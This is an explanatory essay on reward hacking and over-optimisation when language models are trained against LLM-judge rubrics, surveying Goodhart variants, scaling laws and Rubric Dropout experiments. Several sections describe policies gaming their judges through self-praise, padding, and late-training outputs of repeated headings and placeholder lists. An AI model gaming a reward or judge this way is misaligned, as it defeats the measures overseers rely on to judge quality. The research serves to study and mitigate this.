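# Can Changing the Metric at Every Step Prevent Over-Optimisation Against a Language-Model Judge?

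## The search loop, the judge and three ways to change the criteria

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. It gets better at a task when something scores its attempts and favours those that score well. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring by comparing the answer to a sum with the right number or running code against tests. Most writing can't be checked this way. Nobody can compute whether medical advice is sound, and paying doctors to read every draft produced in training would cost far too much. Developers therefore often use a second language model, called the judge, to score the attempts.

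The true objective is what the designers want, such as sound advice. The judge's score is a proxy for it, a number that the system can measure and that usually rises when the advice improves. A process that optimises strongly for the score can raise it through behaviour that does nothing for the true objective, which researchers call reward hacking. Past some point, the score may keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which they call over-optimisation. One proposed remedy is to change the criteria behind the score at every step, so that no two steps are scored in quite the same way. Whether that can work depends on exactly what changes and what stays the same.

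### One step of the loop

The optimiser is whatever produces candidate texts and uses their scores to improve them. In one step, it produces several candidates, and the judge checks each one against the criteria. A formula combines the judge's verdicts on each candidate into one score, and the optimiser then adjusts itself so that its next candidates are more like the high-scoring ones.

The criteria usually take the form of a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since last night and asks what to do. An invented rubric for the answers, with the judge's verdicts on two of them, might look like this:

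| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs that call for urgent care | 4 | yes | no |
| Explains how to dose fever medicine by the child's weight | 3 | no | yes |
| Says how to tell whether the child is drinking enough | 2 | yes | no |
| Is clearly organised | 1 | yes | yes |

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Answer A gets (4 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.7 and answer B gets (3 + 1) / 10 = 0.4. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* to train models on medical and scientific questions, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking it for a single mark from 1 to 10. That did better overall than the fixed sum, but the judge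 then weighs the criteria internally, where nobody can inspect the weighing. Some rubrics also give bad habits negative weights, which lower the score.

Every "yes" and "no" in the table is the judge's opinion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias covers systematic preferences for things like length, flattery, or statements that the answer is correct. In this model, reward hacking means that the bias grows on average during training.

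### Three kinds of optimiser

Best-of-n selection is the simplest method. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The model is not trained in the process, so the only way to optimise harder against the proxy is to raise n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n as high as 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

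Evolutionary search repeats the selection over generations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the version in AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms and mathematical constructions. A language model modifies some of the better-scoring programs, an evaluator scores the offspring, and the best of those are used to start the next round. The evaluator is normally code that the user supplies. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language-model judge instead. Their system splits an instruction into yes-or-no requirements and keeps a population of four solutions. In each of three rounds, the better-scoring half become parents, and the judge's written comments guide the revisions. The list of requirements stays the same throughout. Zhao and colleagues warned that such a search could produce solutions that merely cater to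 the judge's biases.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model that writes the answers, called the policy. Much of the work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt; Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Say the policy also wrote an answer C that meets all four criteria in the fever rubric (1.0) and an answer D that meets only the last two (0.3). The average of the four scores is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.27, so the advantages are +0.37 for A, −0.73 for B, +1.46 for C and −1.10 for D. The update makes answers like A and C more likely and answers like B and D less likely, with a limit on how much one update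 can change the policy. Older methods trained a separate network, the critic, to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need a critic.

An advantage therefore depends only on how an answer compares with the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. If the judge overrates every answer in the group by the same amount, the extra points cancel in the subtraction and do no harm. They don't cancel when the judge favours a feature that only some of the answers contain, so the policy learns to produce more of that feature.

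### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argued in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the law covers at least four mechanisms. All four occur in judged text.

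*Regressional.* Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a judge's verdicts on a borderline criterion are inconsistent, the top scorer among a hundred answers probably ranks first partly because of lucky verdicts. Gao and colleagues showed that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the apparent gain multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, the expected true gain is half the apparent gain. Expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly, so this mechanism alone cannot make a system worse.

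*Extremal.* A relation that holds over the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length in reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If the longer answer was always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep rewarding length far beyond the range of that data, where more words no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better, and they expected this mechanism to be the main cause of the declines in true quality that they measured.

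*Causal* failure can occur when length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. An optimiser that pads an answer makes it longer without adding information. Unlike extremal failure, which needs unusual lengths, this can happen at ordinary lengths because it depends on how the answer got longer.

*Adversarial.* A second party with its own aims influences the metric. The closest example in judged text is an answer that praises itself. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which policies began to praise their own answers during training, for instance by announcing that the advice that followed was the most relevant. The judge often took such a sentence as proof of relevance. Whether self-praise is truly adversarial is debatable, since training can produce it without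 anything resembling an intention. Manheim and Garrabrant define the category broadly enough to include it. Their definition covers the "cobra effect", in which a regulator rewards an agent according to a metric and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator had not considered. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed the snakes. Gao and colleagues reserved the term "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to do that, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

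### What "regenerating the metric" can mean

Three quite different procedures go by this description.

*Redrawing a subset.* The designers write a long list of criteria once, and the system scores each step on a random part of it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a share of each rubric's criteria at random at every training step. This can reverse a ranking. If the draw leaves out the warning signs in the fever rubric, 6 points of weight remain. Answer A then scores 3/6 = 0.5 and answer B scores 4/6 = 0.67, so B wins, although it lost clearly on the full list. All answers in a GRPO group must be scored on the same subset, since otherwise the method would compare scores based on different criteria.

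*Rewriting the criteria.* A language model, the criteria writer, reads the optimiser's current outputs and writes new criteria in response. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, the writer receives pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the current policy and one from a control model, such as the policy before training. It lists the differences that the existing rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After the system merges duplicates, eight pairs yield about eight new criteria, which it adds to the original rubric before the policy updates. If the policy in the fever example began ending every answer with an assurance that the advice was complete, the writer could add a criterion that only answers without the assurance satisfy. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a model that writes long research reports. Its writer produces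 positive criteria for strengths that the rubric does not yet reward and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to look well cited. The system then discards any new criterion on which all current answers score the same, and keeps a limited number of those that separate the answers most. It also continues to apply a set of criteria from before training.

*Refitting to outside judgements* means collecting new verdicts on current outputs from the people whose wishes define the true objective, or from a stand-in for them, and fitting the metric again. The established form is iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which each round collects preferences between pairs of answers, trains a reward model on them, and optimises the policy against that reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this procedure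 with a much larger reward model in place of the human labellers, which makes the rounds cheap enough to repeat.

The procedures differ most in what new information they add. Redrawing adds none, because every subset comes from the same list. Rewriting adds whatever the criteria writer notices in the outputs. In *DR Tulu* it also adds facts from web searches, but the writer's opinion still determines what counts as a strength or a fault. Only refitting adds evidence about what people want, which somebody has to pay for. A good result for one procedure is therefore weak support for the others.

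### The case for regeneration and the case against

Supporters of changing the criteria argue that a shortcut earns reward reliably only while the criteria stay fixed. Yang and colleagues call a criterion that earns the same reward at every step a "stable target". Once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy it, every later step reinforces the shortcut. If the criterion is a stock phrase that recurs across many prompts, such as "well-organized", all of those prompts reinforce the shortcut, and a policy can satisfy the criterion everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. When the criteria change, the shortcut stops earning reward reliably, while an answer that is good in many respects should keep scoring well. Rezaei and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance all the faults and virtues that will emerge during training. *From Holistic Evaluation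 to Structured Criteria*, a survey of work on rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria there is some true reward function that the set misses entirely. A fixed rubric may therefore have a permanent blind spot, which changing the rubric can at least move.

The opposing case is that changing the criteria changes only part of the metric. The same judge applies them at every step, and where a model writes them, it is usually the same model each time. If the judge favours a confident tone, it does so under every rubric. The optimiser therefore still has a stable target: text that this judge will pass under almost any criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept a medical conversation and its answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs with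 the Gemma model and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the experimenters checked their quality by hand, so poorly written reversals may explain some of the unchanged verdicts but are unlikely to explain most of them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar result. Over six rounds of attempts to improve a judge, changing the content of its rubric in rounds two to five brought no progress, and the only gain came from constraining the order of its output. This was tested on a single benchmark, and the aim was to make the judge more accurate rather than to keep changing its criteria, but it suggests that new wording can leave a judge's errors uncorrected.

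*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that rewritten rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so a new trick earns reward until the criteria writer detects it. The criteria writer may share the judge's blind spots, most obviously when the two are the same model, and then it may never detect the trick.

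## How optimising a fixed proxy goes wrong, and what escape would look like

Testing whether changing the criteria helps requires a baseline in which they stay the same. Gao and colleagues provided the standard one in 2022 by optimising harder and harder against one fixed proxy and recording how quality changed.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring quality properly would have meant paying people to compare huge numbers of answers, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels to serve as proxies. The optimiser had access only to a proxy's scores, while the experimenters could see both the proxy's and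 the gold model's. In later experiments, a strong language model often fills the same role as the gold model and is called the gold judge. Neither the gold model nor the gold judge is ground truth, and Gao and colleagues noted that their design cannot capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. For each answer that the optimised model writes, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, in units called nats, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it follows directly from n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. The formulas use its square root, d, as the distance travelled:

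- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The constant α determines how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. Both depend on the proxy, and their values for one method cannot be used for the other. The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot hold at the very start of training.

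With invented best-of-n values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β = 2, where the gain peaks at α²/4β = 1. A distance of 2 means a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of 10 gains 0.83, while picking the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain is gone, although the proxy score has kept rising.

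One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the small proxy picked "A sponge". With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored far lower. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge", so the gold model's scores also need some caution. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

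Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also led to better gold scores. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little, as gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

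Others have since found the same pattern elsewhere, including with rubric rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four possible shapes: true quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Quality can rise throughout even when the proxy is imperfect. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer equally does no harm in best-of-n.

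Performance can also fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO for legal reasoning. The model's accuracy on held-out questions dropped from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats, so a divergence that is safe in one setting is a poor guide to what is safe in another.

### A geometric explanation

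*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains both the early gains and the later losses. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so every reward function has one direction in which it rises fastest. A proxy's error is the angle between its direction and the true reward's.

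A person in a walled field walks north because the proxy points north, but the true direction lies 60° east of north. Each metre north adds cos 60° = 0.5 to the true reward. Early steps help whenever the angle between the proxy and true directions is below 90°. The walker then meets a wall that runs north-west and follows it, since it still leads partly north. The wall's direction is 105° away from the true one, so each metre along it adds 0.71 to the proxy and takes 0.26 off the true reward. If the wall had run only 20° west of north, the angle would have been 80° and the true reward would have kept rising.

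The walls represent limits on what a policy can do. For example, a policy that has stopped taking an action cannot take it any less often. As the path hits more walls, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely the longer optimisation continues.

Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. True reward cannot fall while θ plus the angle between the path and the proxy's direction stays below 90°. The designers can therefore use a stopping rule: stop when the proxy, scaled to length one, gains less than sin θ per unit of distance. With θ = 60° this threshold is 0.87, so the walker stops at the north-west wall, where the gain is 0.71.

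Because the rule is designed for the worst case, it can also stop the walker when continuing would help. A wall running north-east would give the same proxy gain of 0.71 and lead almost straight towards the goal, but the walker would stop there too. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the designers underestimate θ, and for a language model the calculation would at best be a rough approximation.

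Changing the criteria at every step changes the proxy's direction. If the directions scatter evenly around the true one, their errors should largely cancel over many steps, and the path should resemble that of a better proxy. This kind of error, which is drawn anew with each version of the metric, is called fresh error. But a lasting preference of the judge, such as the one for a confident tone, tilts all the directions the same way, so it also tilts their average. This is called shared error, and adding more versions of the metric does not remove it.

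### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A proxy would need no stopping rule if raising it could never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable, and calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. The paper proves that, among all policies that choose their actions by probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rates all policies the same. Geometrically, if the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't remove the problem.

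Finite sets of policies are an exception, but the fever rubric from the previous section shows why this gives little reassurance. Suppose its four criteria, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, were the true objective, and the proxy left out the last one, clear organisation. For single answers this does no harm. If one answer beats another on the total for the other three criteria, it does so by at least 1 point, so the missing point can at most produce a tie. Leaving out the 2-point criterion on drinking does cause harm, because the proxy then ranks an answer that gives only the warning signs (4 points) above one that covers dosing and drinking (3 points on the proxy, but 5 on the true objective).

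A language model, however, writes different answers with different probabilities, which makes even the harmless omission hackable. Suppose one policy always gives the warning signs in a muddled way, which earns 4 points from the proxy and is worth 4. Another gives them in good order nine times out of ten and otherwise writes something useless. The second policy averages a lower proxy score, 3.6, but is worth more, 4.5.

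Every rubric in a changing sequence is almost certainly hackable, and rewriting it will not produce one that is safe under unlimited optimisation. Other theorems show that, under some conditions, optimising a proxy that omits part of the objective can drive true reward arbitrarily low. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking, because the optimiser may never find the policies that raise the proxy score while lowering true reward. If changing the criteria works, it does so by keeping the optimiser away from those policies.

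### Rare but enormous errors

The harm from errors also depends on how often they are extreme. Independent Gaussian noise only slows the gains in quality, because very large errors are rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. An exceptional score then most likely comes from one very large error, and the answer may be no better than average.

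Developers often keep a policy close to its starting model by subtracting a KL-divergence penalty from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy scores while staying very close to the starting model, with no gain in true quality.

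Suppose, for example, that an error above t occurs with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces an error above 1,000 once in a thousand answers raises its average score by at least one point, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. A policy that produces an error above a million once in a million answers also gains at least one point, but with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. The KL penalty for the same gain therefore shrinks as the errors become rarer and larger.

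This worst case probably doesn't apply to rubrics. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it, and a rubric score normally has a fixed maximum. They also found that the scores of the reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed, although they doubted that real errors are independent of quality.

That doubt matters because even Gaussian scores can produce a fall when bad answers have noisier scores than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives this result for problems with right and wrong answers. If right answers score m higher on average, and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is larger by s, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly n = exp(m²/2s²). With m = 1 and s = 0.5, that is about 7 samples. Halving s to 0.25 raises it to about 3,000. A remedy that halved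 s in this way would therefore seem to prevent the fall entirely if it were tested only up to n = 1,000.

### Four kinds of improvement

A remedy can change the curve of true quality in several ways, and they are worth very different amounts.

| Outcome | What true quality does | What the designers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Later peak | Reaches the same best value after more optimisation | More room for error in deciding when to stop |
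| Higher peak | Reaches a better best value | A better model, if they stop in time |
| Shallower fall | Declines more slowly after the peak | Less damage if they don't |
| No fall | Keeps rising or levels off | No need to stop |

The first three soften or delay over-optimisation, and only the last prevents it. They often occur together. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* raises a further possibility, that over-optimisation returns in a different form after each update.

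Gao and colleagues' formula suggests what a successful remedy would need. They considered replacing the proxy k times at equal distances during training, assuming that α and β stay the same for each new proxy. This raises the final gold score by β·d·log k, so the peak is k times as high and k times as far out, but quality still falls after it. If the system instead replaces the proxy every time the policy has moved a fixed, short enough distance, however long training lasts, the formula predicts no fall.

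This argument for changing the metric at every step depends almost entirely on the assumption that each new proxy is as accurate around the current policy as the first one was around the starting model. New human judgements could plausibly achieve this, but it is much less clear that a new rubric from the same criteria writer, applied by the same judge, would. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to break down at very short distances.

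The peak may also have a ceiling. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the true gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). Here σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), only more comparisons can raise the limit. The paper also repeats the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over that range.

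The bound holds for any proxy built from the comparisons, so in this model redrawing or rewording the criteria could not overcome it. Real judges are in a better position, because the model assumes that only the comparisons carry information about quality, whereas a language model already contains a good deal of information about what makes an answer good.

### Why a slower optimiser can look like a cure

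Suppose two training runs both follow the earlier curve, where the gain peaks at d = 2 and is gone by d = 4. The first run uses fixed criteria and reaches d = 4 after 1,000 steps. The second changes its criteria at every step, so successive updates partly cancel and it reaches only d = 2 in the same number of steps. An evaluation at step 1,000 would show no gain for the first run and the full gain of 1 for the second. But the first run had the same gain at step 500, and the second will have lost it by step 2,000. Changing the criteria only delayed the peak and the decline here, and stopping the first run at step 500 would have given the same gain in half the steps.

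The KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments did something similar. Runs with a larger penalty ended at a better gold score than runs that went on into the decline. But at equal KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had only made the policy stop moving sooner. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared a single reward model with a group of five that differed only in their random seeds. The group scored each answer by the lowest of its five scores. In reinforcement learning with the single model, a KL penalty large enough to prevent the fall in true quality also reduced performance considerably. With the group, a penalty one-twentieth the size prevented the fall with no notable loss of performance. Without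 any penalty, using the group only made the fall smaller. In best-of-n sampling, the group showed no fall up to n = 12,500, which is strong evidence for that range but leaves open what happens at larger n.

A fair test therefore compares runs at equal optimisation pressure, which needs careful measurement. KL divergence works reasonably well for a single method, but reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. If changing criteria cause more of this drift, comparing runs at equal KL divergence will make them look better than they are, because less of the divergence came from raising the proxy score. The proxy score is also a poor measure of pressure, because its meaning changes with the criteria. The safest test is to continue both runs until well past the point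 where the fixed-criteria run peaks and then compare their best gold scores, since slower optimisation alone cannot raise a run's best score.

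## Drawing a different subset of criteria at each step

Redrawing a subset of a fixed list of criteria is the easiest way to keep changing the metric. A policy changes substantially only over hundreds of small updates, and the random differences between those updates largely cancel, which leaves the effect of the average score. If the system always draws the criteria from the same distribution, this average is itself a fixed metric, so the optimiser is still maximising a single proxy, with more noise. Yang and colleagues write the objective of their method, Rubric Dropout, as an average over all the shorter rubrics that the draw can produce.

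On the fever rubric, whose criteria are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, answer A earned 7 points and answer B earned 4. Leaving out one criterion at random changes A's lead to −1, 6, 1 or 3 points, depending on whether the missing criterion was worth 4, 3, 2 or 1, so B ranks first in one draw out of four. But A's average lead across the four draws is 2.25 points, three quarters of its lead on the full list, because each criterion is included in three of the four draws.

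### Shared and fresh error

The benefit of averaging depends on how much of the metric's error is shared between versions and how much is new in each version. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a variance of 1, the shared error 0.25 and the new error 0.75, and all three are independent. Scores from a single version then have a variance of 2, and true quality accounts for half of it. Averaging ten versions divides the variance of the new error by ten, which raises true quality's share to 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.075), or about 0.75. With a hundred versions the share is 0.795, and it can never exceed 1/1.25 = 0.80. If true quality and both errors are normally distributed, these shares are also the fraction of an apparent gain that is real under Gao and colleagues' formula.

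The ceiling can also fall during training. The shared error has a variance of 0.25 for answers from the starting model, but training favours answers with more shared error because it is the only kind that reliably raises the reward. If the variance grew to 1, the ceiling would drop to 0.50.

Drawing a random subset of criteria creates the fresh error, which using the full list avoids. In the example, a system that scored every answer on all the criteria would already be at 0.80, while one that redraws a subset starts at 0.50 and needs many steps of averaging to approach 0.80. Everything wrong with the full list counts as shared error, including missing criteria, criteria that reward the wrong thing, and judge errors that are the same for every criterion. If averaging were the only effect, redrawing should therefore do no better than using the whole list. Yang and colleagues found that it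 did somewhat better, which averaging alone does not explain.

### The rule and the baseline runs

Rubric Dropout has one setting, the fraction f of a prompt's criteria to leave out at each step, but it always keeps at least three criteria. The system computes the draw from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so all 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria. The judge still checks every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls, and the experimenters can log the full score alongside the one that trains the policy.

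Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific prompts from RubricHub, a collection of machine-generated rubrics. The rubrics average about 30 criteria for a medical prompt and 27 for a scientific one. GPT-4o mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, it and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from outside the training set. The gold judge cost 20 times as much per word, too much to use on every training answer. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark on scholarly topics. RubricHub's science prompts also come from ResearchQA, so only the individual questions were new.

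With fixed criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on the medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science test, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit.

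One curve could fall while the other rises if the gold judge's errors change as the policy's style changes. Yang and colleagues say they cannot fully rule this out, though the look of the late answers makes it less likely. A gold judge that was only stricter by a constant amount could not produce this pattern.

### What dropping criteria changed

The table gives each run's best gold score and, after the slash, its average over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

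| Test and model size | Fixed criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 / 28.2 | 30.9 / 29.2 | 31.5 / 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 / 23.2 | 28.0 / 23.9 | 28.8 / 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 / 16.3 | 20.1 / 18.0 | 19.8 / 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 / 50.4 | 69.4 / 56.8 | 69.8 / 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 / 41.6 | 62.6 / 47.0 | 63.4 / 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 / 34.4 | 53.6 / 36.8 | 52.3 / 37.8 |

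With dropout, scores fell less from their peak, but they still fell in every run. In the largest science runs, the score fell 21.5 points with the fixed criteria, 18.0 with 30% of the criteria dropped, and 16.4 with 50% dropped, so dropping half the criteria still left about three quarters of the loss. On the medical test, the peaks hardly moved, so a developer who used the gold judge to stop at the best checkpoint would gain little or nothing from dropout. Three of the six science runs with dropout peaked two or more points higher, but each peak is the highest of about thirty noisy measurements.

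Dropout mostly helped with the demanding criteria. At step 600, the two largest science models satisfied the training judge about equally often, on 89.5% of criteria without dropout and 88.3% with half the criteria dropped. The gold judge confirmed 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. Criteria requiring a comparison gained 14 points, from 41.9% to 55.9%, while those requiring an example gained about 4. On the medical test, the score for awareness of the patient's context rose from 31.3% to 44.0%, and the score for communication stayed almost the same.

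Dropping criteria could simply slow optimisation, making the fall shallower by step 600 without preventing over-optimisation. There is some evidence against this. All three of the largest science runs peaked near step 200, and all the runs ended with nearly the same full-rubric score on their training prompts. On the medical prompts, the largest model averaged 98.0% with fixed criteria and 97.6% with half of them dropped, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to show. Yang and colleagues continued the largest fixed run and the 50% run to two full passes through the data in each domain, and the gap in gold score persisted.

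They then compared the two runs at stages where the training judge was crediting the same share of criteria that the gold judge rejected. After the first pass through the data, the dropout run's gold score was 0.2 to 2.5 points higher in every comparison on the medical test, and 1.6 points higher on average on the science test. If dropout had only slowed the same decline, the gold scores should have matched.

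On the medical prompts, they also varied the fraction of criteria dropped. The late average was 28.2% with fixed criteria, 28.7% when dropping 20% of them, 29.2% at 30%, 28.5% at 40%, 30.1% at 50% and 27.7% at 60%. The dip at 40% suggests that chance alone moves these numbers by about a point. Dropping 60% probably leaves too few criteria to cover what makes an answer good. That run stopped 60 steps early, and further decline was likely, so its complete late average may be even lower.

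### Where the benefit could come from

Yang and colleagues base their explanation on noise. Let w be a criterion's weight and δ an answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. The answer's lead over the group is the sum of w·δ over all criteria. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, it contributes (1 − f)·w·δ on average, so the expected lead is (1 − f) times the full one. GRPO removes this factor, which is the same for every answer, when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The variance of the lead is f(1 − f) times the sum of w²δ². Squaring gives one large term far more influence than many small ones, so the variance is largest when the lead comes from a single criterion.

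Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. The first gets its whole lead from a single criterion, perhaps because it opens with a tidy summary. The second is half a point ahead on each of eight criteria. With f = 0.5, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, a standard deviation of 2. The second answer's lead has a standard deviation of about 0.7 and usually lies between 1.3 and 2.7. Noisy updates make slower progress, so training should learn the tidy summary more slowly than the broad improvement. Yang and colleagues call this a motivating intuition and say they have not established it as the mechanism.

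There are reasons to doubt that it is the main one. They note that f(1 − f) is greatest at f = 0.5, the best setting in their sweep, though they don't rely on the match. Because GRPO rescales the scores, the noise matters only relative to the lead. That ratio grows with f/(1 − f), which has no peak at 0.5.

The noise also averages out within a step when a criterion recurs across prompts. If 60 of the prompts in one step ask for a well-organised answer, a draw at f = 0.5 keeps that criterion in about 30 of them, give or take 4. A shortcut that works everywhere, the kind Yang and colleagues worry about most, would therefore still receive about half its usual reward at every step. A shortcut that raises the judge's scores on most criteria at once would look like the broad improvement, and dropout would barely affect it.

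GRPO's rescaling may matter more than the noise. Yang and colleagues point out that the derivation describes the lead before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, and this division changes the result. In a group that contains only answers A and B from the fever example, GRPO always gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, however narrow the win. A gets +1 on the full rubric, but when one criterion is dropped at random, A wins three draws out of four, so its average advantage is only +0.5. An answer that was ahead on every draw would keep its +1. Larger groups reduce the effect, but random omission still shifts reward away from answers that depend on one heavy criterion, and more steps do not cancel the shift.

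*MO-GRPO* (2025) found a related imbalance. When GRPO sums several rewards, those with the highest variance have the most influence on its advantages. Occasionally leaving out a dominant criterion gives the others more influence. Under this explanation, the target is still fixed, but it differs slightly from the full rubric and may be better.

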